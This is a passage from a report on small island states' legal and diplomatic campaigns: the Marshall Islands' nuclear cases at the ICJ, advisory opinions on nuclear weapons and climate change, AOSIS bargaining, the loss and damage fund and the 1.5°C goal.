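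All six judges from nuclear-armed countries voted for the British objection, along with the judges from Japan and Italy, two American allies. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American campaign group that supported the cases, pointed out that Ronny Abraham, the Court's President, who broke the tie, was French. Krisch (2016), in *Capitulation in The Hague*, wrote that the Court had given in to the nuclear powers behind "the veneer of formalist legal reasoning". Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, saw the same reluctance to deal with nuclear weapons that the Court had shown in 1974.

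The voting pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the judges protected their own governments. Abraham explained that he had originally doubted the Court's recent rulings on what counts as a dispute but now felt bound by them. The judges from Slovakia and Australia, which also rely on American protection, voted against Britain on this point.

### Was the awareness requirement sound?

The first argument for the requirement is fairness to the state being sued. The Court reasoned that if a lawsuit could create its own dispute, the respondent would have no chance to react to the complaint before being taken to court. Judge Xue added that "surprise" litigation could make states less willing to accept compulsory jurisdiction, according to the Court's summary of the judges' opinions. Judge Owada saw awareness as the common element in the Court's earlier decisions, because it distinguishes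 a legal dispute from a mere difference of opinion.

Judge Crawford disputed that reading of the earlier decisions when he dissented in the Pakistan case (Crawford 2016, *Dissenting opinion of Judge Crawford*). He found that judges had sometimes mentioned awareness as a fact but had never made it a legal condition. Neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever before rejected an entire case because no dispute existed on the day of filing. The majority relied heavily on a judgment between Nicaragua and Colombia that the Court delivered on 17 March 2016, the day after the hearings in the British case ended, so the Marshall Islands had no opportunity to address it.

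Crawford also relied on a principle dating from 1924, that the Court should overlook a defect if the applicant could fix it simply by filing again. The Court had used this principle in 2008 to let Croatia's case against Serbia continue. By October 2016 Britain knew what the Marshall Islands was accusing it of, so requiring a new application would have achieved little. Even Judge Bhandari, who voted with the majority, complained that the Marshall Islands could give notice and bring the same case again, and he wanted the Court to rule on the other objections too.

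It is reasonable to expect a government to tell another government its accusations before suing. The Marshall Islands could easily have written to London, and not doing so was a mistake that good legal advice might have prevented. But the Court had said that formal notice was unnecessary, and repeated this in its judgment. The Court's decision to raise the standard after the hearings, and then refuse to let the Marshall Islands meet it, was much harder to justify.

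Judge Tomka also pointed out that warning a state before suing it can defeat the claim. Britain had reserved the right to change its declaration with immediate effect. If the Marshall Islands had sent a letter in 2013, Britain could have excluded nuclear disputes before the case reached the Court. The danger is smaller when jurisdiction comes from a treaty that the respondent can't leave immediately. In October 2019 The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note accusing it of breaching the Genocide Convention, and sued under that treaty a month later. Myanmar argued that no dispute existed, but the Court rejected this in 2022, relying on the note, Myanmar's silence and UN investigators' reports. The Court kept the awareness requirement but showed that an applicant can meet it without much difficulty.

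### The states that were missing

The casting vote mattered less than it first appears, because Tomka voted to end the British case even though he thought a dispute existed, making the second vote 9 to 7. He thought the judges could not assess Britain's willingness to disarm without hearing from the other nuclear powers it would have to negotiate with. Xue similarly doubted whether the Court could treat a collective failure to disarm as a series of two-sided disputes.

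Britain made a related objection based on the Monetary Gold rule, named after a 1954 case. Under this rule, the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of a state that is not before it. Crawford thought the judges should have heard the case in full, because they could not know whether the rule applied until they had examined what Article VI required. This was a good answer to the legal objection, but it didn't solve the practical problem that one government, even if ordered to negotiate in good faith, cannot produce a disarmament treaty alone.

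The French cases did not have this weakness. France could stop its own atmospheric tests whatever China or the United States did, and anyone with the right instruments could check whether it had. The Marshall Islands made a more ambitious claim, so its remedy depended on states it could not bring to court.

### Costs and consequences

In February 2017, less than five months after the judgment, the United Kingdom rewrote its declaration to make such suits harder to bring, as another nuclear-armed state had done in 1974 after being sued. The new declaration excluded disputes about nuclear weapons or disarmament unless the treaty's four other recognised nuclear-weapon states, China, France, Russia and the United States, also consented and took part in the case. It also required six months' written notice of any claim. Since Britain can still amend the declaration at any time, it can use those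 six months to exclude a claim before it is filed. The Marshall Islands had not refiled before the change, which closed the route that Bhandari had described.

The cases cost the Marshall Islands little money because its lawyers worked without fees. The judgment in the British case names 21 people on the country's side and lists only two as holding Marshallese government posts. Most of the others were foreign lawyers, academics and students. A country this small could hardly have staffed such a case itself, but relying on foreigners also made it easier for critics to portray the cases as a foreign campaign. Tomka accepted that the country had not been particularly active on nuclear disarmament for some time before 2013.

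Tony de Brum, who had seen the Bravo explosion as a nine-year-old, was the cases' strongest connection to the islands. As foreign minister, he became the public face of the lawsuits and one of the two official representatives in the British case. His political support at home was less secure than his reputation abroad, and he lost his seat in parliament in November 2015. He still addressed the judges in The Hague the following March, after a new government had taken office. That government continued the cases, which suggests that they had some backing beyond one minister. De Brum died in August 2017.

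The United States also took no obvious steps to punish the Marshall Islands for suing, and it renewed the Compact in 2024. But both suits against the United States had already failed by then, so this is weak evidence that a dependent state can safely sue its patron.

The Marshall Islands gained mostly attention. Pedersen and Brixey-Williams connect the cases with the wider effort, already under way at Nayarit, to alert governments to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. The rulings left the Article VI claim undecided, so the country could go on making it, and half of the judges in the British case had agreed that there was a real dispute. But the cases did not eliminate any warheads, and one of the few available defendants had become almost impossible to sue over nuclear weapons.

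### A checklist for judging a suit

- **Consent to jurisdiction.** The claimant should look for a treaty or declaration that covers the dispute and that the respondent cannot quickly leave. If only minor contributors to the danger have consented, a victory will leave most of it in place.
- **A documented dispute.** Before filing, the claimant should send a dated letter that names the respondent, the conduct and the rule it has broken. A denial helps, and so does silence when the accusation plainly calls for an answer. General speeches to a conference are poor substitutes. Where the respondent can withdraw its consent at once, the claimant has to weigh the value of a warning against the risk of losing the forum.
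- **A remedy the Court can order.** The respondent should be able to carry out the order alone, and outsiders should be able to see whether it has done so. "Stop testing in the atmosphere" passes this test much more easily than "negotiate disarmament".
- **Value if the case is lost.** The claimant should decide beforehand what would still be worth having after a dismissal, such as a binding promise, official documents or support for a later treaty. It should subtract what the attempt might cost, including the chance that the respondent withdraws its consent and leaves the next exposed state with nobody to sue.

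## Asking a court for an advisory opinion: from nuclear weapons to climate change

The Marshall Islands lost its cases before the judges considered whether nuclear-armed states were breaking the law. A request for an advisory opinion is less likely to end that way, because its supporters don't have to prove that a dispute exists.

Supporters of a request must find a body with the authority to ask the court, then draft a question and win that body's approval. Governments file written evidence and argue at hearings. Once the court answers, everyone involved has to work out what the answer means. Small island states went through this process over nuclear weapons between 1993 and 1996, over greenhouse gases and the sea between 2021 and 2024, and over climate change as a whole between 2019 and 2025.

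### Finding a body that may ask

The nuclear campaign began outside governments. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces it to the World Court Project, led by associations of lawyers, doctors and peace campaigners. They first tried the World Health Organization (WHO), whose assembly asked the International Court of Justice in May 1993 whether using nuclear weapons in war would breach a state's obligations, given the effects on health and the environment.

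The Court refused to answer, by 11 votes to 3, because it found the question outside the scope of the WHO's activities. The judges accepted that the WHO could deal with the medical effects of nuclear weapons, but reasoned that those effects are the same whether an attack is legal or not, so legality was not the WHO's concern. Doctors could fairly reply that medicine can do little after a nuclear war, so prevention is the only useful health policy.

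The refusal did little damage because the campaigners had also gone to the General Assembly, which is not limited in this way. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records that the Assembly made its request on 15 December 1994. On 8 July 1996 the Court rejected the WHO's request and answered the Assembly's.

Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu later found a way to ask a court for an opinion without winning a vote. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea hears disputes about the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its rules also let it give an advisory opinion when an international agreement related to the Convention's purposes provides for one, and they set no minimum number of parties to that agreement. On 31 October 2021, as the Glasgow climate conference opened, the two countries signed a treaty that created the Commission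 of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law and authorised it to ask the tribunal for opinions. Several other small island states joined. The Commission sent its request on 12 December 2022.

Some governments objected that the Convention does not expressly give the full tribunal the power to issue advisory opinions. The tribunal had rejected that argument in a 2015 fisheries case, and it unanimously rejected it again. Large emitters had no chance to lobby against the request beforehand, because the request did not require their votes.

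### Drafting the question

| Body and year | What it asked |
|---|---|
| World Health Organization, 1993 | Would the use of nuclear weapons in war breach a state's obligations, given its effects on health and the environment? |
| General Assembly, 1994 | Does international law permit the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance? |
| Commission of Small Island States, 2022 | What specific duties do parties to the law of the sea convention have to prevent marine pollution linked to climate change, and to protect the sea from its effects? |
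| General Assembly, 2023 | What must states do under international law to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow for those that have caused significant harm? |

The Assembly asked what was practically a yes-or-no question about nuclear weapons. Judges who could imagine one lawful use, however remote, could not give the campaigners the complete prohibition they wanted. Opponents also called the question vague and abstract, and warned that an answer might disturb disarmament talks. The Court can refuse to answer, but does so only for "compelling reasons", and it found none.

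The Commission assumed that duties existed and asked what they were. It asked about a single treaty, which suited a specialised tribunal, and did not ask what should happen to a state that broke the rules.

The drafters of the 2023 climate question asked about both states' duties and the legal consequences. They also asked the Court to have "particular regard" to a long list of treaties and principles, including human rights law, the law of the sea and the duty of due diligence. Each item gave the judges a reason to look beyond the climate treaties, whose terms the large emitters had helped to negotiate. The question mentioned small island developing states but named no polluter, which made it easier for large emitters to let the request through but also meant that the Court would not find any of them in breach.

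### Winning approval

The nuclear request passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. That was a simple majority, but the Assembly's two-thirds rule would have required 86 votes in favour, given the 43 against.

Palau made the first attempt to get an advisory opinion on climate change. In September 2011 its president told the General Assembly that Palau and the Marshall Islands would seek one on states' responsibility for emissions that harm other countries. The United States objected, and the proposal never came to a vote. Both island states depended heavily on American money, so they were badly placed to lead a campaign that the United States opposed.

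In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu took up the idea and began lobbying Pacific governments. Vanuatu's government adopted it, and by September 2021 was leading a group of small island states in seeking an opinion, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. Vanuatu then built a core group of 18 countries, including Antigua and Barbuda, Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Germany, New Zealand, Sierra Leone, Singapore and Vietnam. Because the membership was so wide, most regions had a government that could lobby its neighbours, and the drafters had to settle many objections before the text reached the full Assembly.

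On 29 March 2023 the Assembly adopted the request without a vote, and 132 of its 193 members co-sponsored it. Burri (2024), in *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, notes that this was the first time every UN member had assented to a request for an advisory opinion. The judges later cited the number of sponsors and the absence of a vote as signs of how much governments wanted an answer.

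It is hard to say which of several differences explains why Vanuatu succeeded where Palau had failed. Vanuatu had no single patron, and its coalition was far larger. Governments had also had longer to become disappointed with the climate talks. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Hearings on the Obligations of States* (2024) identifies the central motive for the request as dissatisfaction with those talks and with the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty since 2015. Consensus also hid much reluctance. The 61 members that did not co-sponsor, including the United States, never had to record a position, and a government that let the question pass could still argue for a very limited answer.

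### Evidence and argument

In the nuclear case, 28 states filed written statements and 22 spoke, according to the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons* (1996). The Marshall Islands, Samoa and Solomon Islands did both, and Nauru filed a written statement. Lijon Eknilang, a Rongelap islander who had lived through the fallout from the Bravo nuclear test as a child, was one of the speakers for the Marshall Islands. She said that exposed women had miscarried and given birth to deformed babies. No American court had given that evidence a full hearing, and the United States could not use the 1986 settlement to keep it out of the court in The Hague.

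The climate case was several times larger than the nuclear weapons case. States and organisations filed 91 written statements and 62 comments on one another's arguments, and 96 states and 11 organisations spoke at the hearings in December 2024. The work strained small legal offices, and Kiribati, Nauru and Vanuatu were among those that asked for more time. The Court moved the deadline for written statements from October 2023 to March 2024. Campaign groups could submit material for governments and intergovernmental organisations to cite, but it did not become part of the case file. The students therefore spoke as members of official delegations, including one on Vanuatu's.

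Vanuatu's team also included lawyers from Guam, Cambridge and Amsterdam. Rich countries hire outside counsel too, though critics had cited the Marshall Islands' foreign lawyers to question whether its case was really its own. The list of speakers in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) shows that Tuvalu, Australia and Saudi Arabia all used barristers from the same London chambers.

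The participants agreed that the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, were the best available scientific evidence, and some of the panel's authors met the judges before the hearings. The participants disagreed mainly over which law applied. Saudi Arabia argued that states' duties came only from the three climate treaties: the 1992 framework convention, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Germany treated the framework convention and the Paris Agreement as decisive, and denied that the Paris Agreement creates any legal duty to compensate. Germany had helped to draft the question as a member of Vanuatu's core group, but it opposed much of the answer that Vanuatu wanted.

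Antigua and Barbuda replied that a treaty does not abolish an important rule of customary law without saying so, and that nothing in the climate treaties showed such an intention. Vanuatu went furthest. With a regional organisation of Melanesian states, it asked the Court to declare that the conduct of a few large emitters had broken international law and required reparations.

### The answer on nuclear weapons

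The International Court of Justice (1996) agreed by 13 votes to 1 to answer the General Assembly's question about nuclear weapons, then voted separately on each part of its reply.

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No rule prohibits them completely and universally as such | 11–3 |
| Any threat or use must comply with the UN Charter's limits on force and with the law of armed conflict | Unanimous |
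| Threat or use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot decide about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake | 7–7, decided by the President's casting vote |
| States must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude them | Unanimous |

The Court was less evenly divided over illegality than the tied vote suggests. Three of the seven judges who voted against that paragraph (Koroma, Shahabuddeen and Weeramantry) did so because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance. Ten of the 14 judges therefore considered their use unlawful at least as a general rule.

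Both sides could claim success. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet from a disarmament campaign, says the court found nuclear weapons "generally illegal". Nuclear-armed governments could point to the exception, which is close to their stated reason for keeping the weapons. The words "in any circumstance" in the question had led the judges to consider the hardest case, on which they could not agree. They were unanimous on several limits, so a question about which limits apply would probably have produced a stronger text.

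Small states benefited most from passages that the campaigners had not asked for. Nobody had asked about disarmament talks, but the Court's statement that states must conclude them became the basis of the Marshall Islands' lawsuits in 2014. The judges also wrote that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. That sentence mattered little to the result in 1996, but it became important in the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change.

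### Greenhouse gases as pollution of the sea

The sea tribunal answered the Commission on 21 May 2024, holding that greenhouse gas emissions are pollution under the Convention. The Convention defines pollution as substances or energy that humans introduce into the sea, directly or indirectly, and that cause harm or are likely to. Carbon dioxide is a substance, and it makes seawater more acidic when it dissolves. The heat that greenhouse gases trap is energy, and the ocean absorbs most of it. The Convention therefore already required its parties to control these emissions, even though diplomats finished it in 1982, before any climate treaty existed.

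Governments must take all necessary measures to reduce this pollution, and the tribunal applied a stringent standard of due diligence to their efforts because the risks to the sea are serious. It also held that complying with the Paris Agreement is not enough to satisfy the Convention. This was a considerable gain for the islands, since that agreement largely lets each government choose its own target.

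The Commission's question limited the opinion. The answer concerned only the Convention's 170 or so parties, which do not include the United States, and only harm to the sea, not drought or heat on land. The tribunal said little about compensation because the Commission had not asked about it. But the opinion was very well timed, because participants in the larger climate case still had almost three months, until 15 August, to use the tribunal's reasoning in their written comments. The International Court of Justice later gave this reasoning great weight, as Foster (2025) points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*.

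### The duty to prevent harm to the climate

The Court delivered its climate opinion on 23 July 2025. All 14 judges, including those from China, France, India and the United States, agreed on every point. The 14 included Ronny Abraham, whose casting vote had helped to end the Marshall Islands' case against Britain.

The judges first rejected the argument that the climate treaties exclude all other law. A special rule displaces a general one only if the two conflict or if the states that made the special rule evidently meant it to. The Court found neither a conflict nor such an intention. It also relied on the fact that the Assembly had asked about duties "under international law" without restriction.

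This allowed the Court to apply the customary duty to prevent cross-border harm. A minority of participants argued that the duty covers only direct damage, such as a factory in one country poisoning a river in the next, and that climate change is too global and cumulative to count. The judges rejected this because the Court's 1996 statement of the duty had referred to areas beyond national control. They concluded that the duty had never been limited to neighbours and that it protects the climate system too.

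The duty begins when there is a risk of significant harm, before any harm has occurred. The judges assess that risk by combining the likelihood and severity of the harm, and they expect more of a state as either one rises. If the combined effect of countries' emissions is dangerous, every contributor has to act, even if each country's emissions might be harmless on their own and its share of the danger is hard to determine. The judges wrote this about greenhouse gases, but much of it could apply to other dangers with many contributors, possibly including AI.

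For the climate, the Court called the standard of due diligence "stringent", and its reasoning shows what a government has to do:

- It must pass laws that can achieve deep and rapid cuts in emissions, and then monitor and enforce them.
- It must seek out the relevant science and use readily available technology.
- It must assess the effects of particularly significant new projects, and sometimes notify and consult other countries.
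- It may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay when there are plausible signs of serious danger.

The judges expect more from rich and technically capable states than from poor ones. But they did not divide the world into two fixed groups, and a country's duties grow as its economy does.

The same standard limits a government's freedom under the Paris Agreement. Each party has to submit a national climate plan every five years, and some participants had argued that each party could decide what its plan contained. The Court held that each plan must represent the state's highest possible ambition and be more demanding than its last, and that all the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

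A government that leaves the Paris Agreement, as the United States has done, still has these duties under customary law. The Court suggested that a country which complies with the climate treaties is probably meeting most of its customary duties. A country outside the treaties has to show by other means that its policies are good enough.

Companies produce much of the world's fossil fuel, and some participants argued that states are not responsible for what private businesses emit. The judges found that a state that fails to regulate the companies under its jurisdiction with due diligence is responsible for its own failure, so nobody has to prove that it controlled them. Foster calls this duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion. The Court added that licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising production may also be unlawful, which Foster thought was perhaps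 the opinion's greatest surprise.

The Court also made two findings on rising seas that help island states whether or not emitters change their behaviour. It found that parties to the law of the sea convention need not redraw their maritime charts as coastlines retreat, and that a state which loses its territory does not necessarily cease to exist. For Kiribati, which gets most of its government revenue from fishing rights, the first finding may be worth more than any compensation it is likely to receive.

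### Causation and compensation

The Court held that states have duties to the international community as a whole to protect the climate, so any country may demand that another stop breaching them. A country that has not been injured cannot claim compensation for itself, but it may demand that the wrongdoer compensate the victims. Foster reports that scholars think the Court had never before accepted so clearly that any state may act on such a breach.

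The judges rejected two positions on causation. Several participants had argued that nobody could prove it when almost every country has emitted greenhouse gases for decades, while others wanted the Court to presume it. The judges said that a claimant need not prove damage to show that a state broke the law, or to demand that it stop. But a claimant that asks for reparation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful conduct and the claimant's loss.

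The Court split this test into two parts for climate damage. The claimant must show that climate change caused the event or trend, and then how far the resulting damage is due to a particular state. Scientific evidence can often establish the first part. On the second, the judges noted that researchers can calculate each country's total contribution to emissions, past and present. An injured state may bring a claim against one wrongdoer without pursuing all the others.

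Suppose a cyclone does $100 million of damage in Vanuatu, and scientists attribute $40 million of it to climate change. A country that produced 10% of the warming would not automatically owe $4 million, because the Court said that the unlawful act is failing to take the measures due diligence requires, not emitting greenhouse gases in itself. If a quarter of that country's contribution came from such a failure, a court that divided the loss in proportion would award $1 million. The opinion does not prescribe this or any other calculation, and experts could take years to work out what the country would have emitted had it taken those measures.

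A state that has broken its duties must still perform them, and must end any continuing breach. If the claimant proves that the breach caused the harm, full reparation may include rebuilding infrastructure or restoring ecosystems where that is possible, and money where it is not. When the exact loss is uncertain, a court may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum based on the evidence and fairness. It may also order an apology or a public acknowledgement.

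### Open questions and disagreements

Vanuatu did not get the declaration it had asked for. The judges said the Assembly had asked about states in general, so they would not decide whether any particular country had broken the law. They also gave vulnerable countries no stronger remedies than other injured states, even though the question specifically mentioned small island states. And they declined to treat "polluter pays" as a rule that applies directly between states.

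The court did not decide when the duties began, and more money depends on that than on any other question it left open. A state is responsible only for breaking rules that bound it at the time. Germany had pointed out that the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, while Vanuatu said that governments had known of the danger since the 1960s. About 58% of all human emissions up to 2019 came before 1990, so the starting date could decide whether more than half of the total counts.

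Lawyers also disagree about the status of the 1.5°C limit. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. The Court held that later decisions at climate conferences had made 1.5°C the primary goal. In *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations*, IISD interprets this as making the target legally binding. Burri (2025), in *The ICJ’s Opinion on Climate Change*, notes that the judges avoided saying so, and doubts that governments had really agreed, since several told the Court they saw the goal less strictly. The difference may matter little in practice, because the Court measures each country's plan against 1.5°C either way. But Burri warns that governments may become reluctant to endorse scientific findings at conferences if judges later treat those endorsements as law. That seems a real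 danger, particularly for islands that rely on conference texts.

More broadly, he criticises the Court for siding with majorities. He found that roughly 80% of participants wanted it to look beyond the climate treaties, apply the duty of prevention and accept that states could be responsible for breaches, while about 12% opposed this. The majority consisted largely of developing countries and small islands, and the states in the minority contain about half of the world's people. Only 47% of participants had said there was a binding human right to a healthy environment, but the Court recognised the right anyway. Foster is much more favourable and considers the opinion a diligent and reasoned account of existing law.

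Both views have some merit. The Court had already stated the rules behind its finding on prevention many times, and no participant whose submission Burri had examined by the time of the hearings denied that the duty of prevention exists in customary law. The right to a healthy environment has weaker support, and governments that lost the argument have more reason to resist it.

The judges disagreed more in their separate opinions than in their votes. According to Foster, Judges Bhandari and Cleveland thought the Court should have spoken more forcefully about fossil fuel production. Burri notes that Judge Xue, who is Chinese, disapproved of the limits the opinion placed on China's freedom to emit.

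The opinion also did not remove the need for a state to consent before it can be sued. The climate treaties let states choose whether to accept a court's jurisdiction over disputes, so an island that wants compensation still has to find a large emitter that has agreed to be sued. Vanuatu went back to the General Assembly for a follow-up resolution in 2026. Governments continued to negotiate over emissions and money mainly in the climate talks, where small islands had been bargaining with the same large emitters for more than 30 years.

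## Bargaining with major emitters inside the climate treaties

Small islands negotiate directly in the climate talks with the countries whose emissions endanger them, and in principle each island has a veto. The parties to the 1992 framework convention on climate change never agreed on a voting rule, so their annual conferences, known as COPs, take nearly all decisions by consensus. A proposal passes if no government formally objects. Chairs have occasionally overruled a lone objector, such as Bolivia in 2010, but they could hardly do this to China or the United States.

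A veto gives the most bargaining power to a government that can do without an agreement. If the talks collapse, a large emitter can carry on as before, while Tuvalu loses another year of climate action. An island that blocks a weak text may get no text at all, and the other negotiators know this. Small islands have therefore relied on allies, on proposing draft text early, and on the embarrassment a rich country may feel when it refuses them in public.

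### An alliance of small islands

In 1989 the Maldives hosted a conference of small island states, which declared that the world's nations had "a moral obligation" to stabilise and then reduce greenhouse gases, according to E-International Relations' *Climate Ideas as Drivers of Pacific Islands’ Regional Politics and Cooperation*. A year later, 24 states founded the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), led by the Maldives, Vanuatu, and Trinidad and Tobago. The alliance had 39 members when *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, 2012) reviewed its record. Together they accounted for less than 1% of the world's land, people, economic output or emissions.

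Many island states sent only one or two delegates to talks that ran several meetings at once, so they had to divide the work. They did this through AOSIS, which still has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter (Wilkinson and Gmeiner 2025, *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight*).

The alliance's first success was winning a seat on the Bureau, the committee that helps run the conferences, where only the UN's five regional groups had held seats. Its first chair, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert Van Lierop, also led one of the working groups that negotiated the 1992 convention. Evidence of damage was still thin, and Van Lierop argued that the islands could not wait for more: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Carbon Brief's *Timeline* credits his next proposal with the first reference to "loss and damage". The term covers both the climate harm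 that countries cannot avoid by cutting emissions or adapting and the dispute over who should pay for it.

### From an insurance pool to a voluntary fund

In December 1991, Vanuatu submitted *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). The proposal would have made industrialised countries pay into a pool for the most vulnerable islands and low-lying coastal states. Half of each country's contribution would have depended on its share of the industrialised countries' total economic output, and half on its share of their carbon dioxide emissions. A country with 30% of the output and 40% of the emissions would have paid 35% of the total. Vanuatu took this formula from a 1963 convention on compensation for nuclear accidents.

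The scheme was cautious, since nobody would have paid anything for at least ten years, and then only if the sea had risen as fast or as far as the parties had agreed in advance. An island could have claimed once the sea had passed set levels both worldwide and on its own coast. It would have had to show a loss from sea level rise, but not to trace that loss to a particular emitter, which is what makes climate lawsuits so difficult. The scheme would also have assigned a value to things without a market price, such as a homeland.

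Industrialised countries did not accept the insurance proposal from the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). The 1992 convention kept only the word "insurance", in a list of measures that governments should consider for vulnerable countries. AOSIS later made broader proposals. In a submission to the talks, AOSIS (2012) asked for insurance against extreme weather, compensation for slow damage such as rising seas, and help with managing risk. In 2013 governments created a body to work on loss and damage, but it had no money to give to victims. The 2015 Paris Agreement has a separate article on loss and damage, but the United States insisted on a sentence in the accompanying decision saying that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation.

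Governments finally agreed to set up a fund at COP27 in Egypt in November 2022. Floods had devastated Pakistan a few months earlier, and Pakistan was then chairing the G77, the main bloc of developing countries. COP28 put the fund into operation a year later. The table compares the 1991 proposal with the fund's mandate, as given in UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*.

| | Insurance pool (proposed 1991) | Loss and damage fund (agreed 2022) |
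|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Industrialised countries, by compulsory levy | Any country that volunteers |
| How much | A formula based on output and emissions | Whatever each country pledges |
| Who can receive money | The most vulnerable islands and low-lying coastal states | Particularly vulnerable developing countries |
| What it covers | Sea level rise | Extreme weather and slow changes, including losses that are not economic |
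| What releases the money | Agreed sea levels, followed by a valid claim | Approval by the fund's board |

The fund covers more kinds of harm and more countries than Vanuatu had proposed, but without the levy. Countries pledged about $661 million at COP28 and only about $144 million over the next two years, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund* reports that when the board designed a start-up phase, members from rich countries had its budget cut from around $300 million to $250 million. The board reserved half of the $250 million for small islands and the poorest countries.

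By 7 July 2026 the fund had about $474 million available. Donors had pledged another $197 million without yet signing agreements, and had signed agreements for a further $128 million but not paid it (Palmuu 2026, *Loss & Damage Fund*). The board then added $92 million to the start-up phase, bringing it to $342 million. Developing countries had already requested $2.8 billion, so the fund can offer them roughly 12% of what they asked for.

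None of that money had reached a developing country by 22 September 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026). Nepal had asked for $20 million after floods in August killed more than 1,400 people and did an estimated $2.7 billion of damage. On 22 October the board held its first emergency meeting and agreed to set aside about the $20 million Nepal had requested. The campaign statement *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (Fill The Fund, 2026) called this a historic step but "a fraction of the need".

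The islands clearly succeeded in changing the language of climate policy, which now accepts an idea that rich countries had dismissed. They also gained a permanent fund, but no one has a legal duty to pay into it. The fund has so far provided almost no money, and it gives emitters no reason to change their conduct. The 1991 formula would have given them one, because it would have charged a country less if it cut its emissions faster than the others.

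### The 1.5°C goal

Before the 2009 conference in Copenhagen, large emitters were converging on 2°C as the limit for global warming. AOSIS demanded 1.5°C, arguing that low-lying atolls might not survive 2°C. The leaders who drafted the Copenhagen Accord, including those of the United States and China, chose 2°C and promised only to consider 1.5°C in a review by 2015. Several governments, including Tuvalu's, objected, so the conference took note of the accord instead of adopting it. The Maldives, like Tuvalu an atoll state, had urged everyone to accept it.

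The review gave the islands a date and a forum for pressing their demand, though it could easily have sidelined it. Between 2013 and 2015 negotiators questioned dozens of scientists, and the experts' final report rejected the view that warming of up to 2°C was safe. The Paris Agreement then included 1.5°C as the more ambitious of its two limits. The French think tank IDDRI regards small islands as a crucial group in securing this goal.

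At the Paris conference, governments also asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C. The report, published in 2018, found that meeting the goal would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Many governments and companies then adopted that date as their target.

The 1.5°C goal is the island states' most successful demand on paper, and the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion gave it more legal force than its wording in Paris suggested. It brought no money, and its effect on what governments do is harder to judge. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming, compared with forecasts of 3 to 3.5°C at the time of the Paris conference. Cheap solar panels and batteries probably explain much of that improvement. The goal may have helped by encouraging governments to support those industries, but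 nobody can say how much of the roughly half-degree improvement is due to the islands.

### The High Ambition Coalition

In 2015 Tony de Brum, the Marshallese foreign minister who had taken nuclear-armed states to court, brought together ministers from rich and poor countries in private meetings. They wanted a binding agreement with a long-term goal in line with the science, a review of national targets every five years, and a common system for tracking progress. The group went public as the High Ambition Coalition on 8 December, in the last week of the Paris conference, with the European Union and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States joined a day later and Brazil soon after.

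For two decades the talks had divided rich countries from poor ones, and China and India had negotiated alongside the islands in the G77. A coalition of rich and poor countries made it awkward for a large developing country to resist stronger terms in the name of the poor, because many of the poorest countries were asking for those terms. It also gave the United States and the European Union partners that were hard to accuse of protecting rich economies.

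That advantage is also the main reason to doubt how much the islands achieved. The United States already wanted most of what the coalition asked of it, since American negotiators had long sought rules that would let them check China's progress. The United States and China had announced their own plans to limit emissions in November 2014, before de Brum's group existed. In the final hours in Paris, American negotiators got "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' emission targets, and no one in the coalition walked out.

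The coalition's greatest success was legal. The Paris Agreement requires countries to submit regular national plans and emissions reports and to review progress collectively every five years, though these duties cover procedure more than the size of each country's cuts. The coalition won no money, and its members have continued to license oil and gas fields. It also made "high ambition" a phrase that governments wanted to be associated with, though this required very little of them.

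### Why large emitters gave ground

Most researchers agree that the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) has had more influence than its members' size would predict. Betzold (2010), in *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations*, examined the talks from 1990 to 1997 and argued that weak states can draw on outside sources of power. The islands used scientific findings, appealed to moral concerns and presented their interests as everyone's. They also prepared early, and in 1994 they submitted the first draft of a protocol to cut emissions. The draft helped to set the agenda but had far less effect on the final targets. It called for a 20% cut by 2005, whereas the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required a cut of about 5% from industrialised countries by 2012.

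*Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations* (Águeda Corneloup and Mol, 2014) follows three of the islands' demands through the Copenhagen talks: the 1.5°C limit, money for adaptation and a legally binding outcome. It finds that the islands relied especially on moral claims, and secured a "surprisingly large part" of their agenda through coalitions with other governments and campaigners. That assessment is generous, since the accord was not binding and endorsed a 2°C limit. It looks better in hindsight, because the review promised in the accord kept the 1.5°C limit under consideration.

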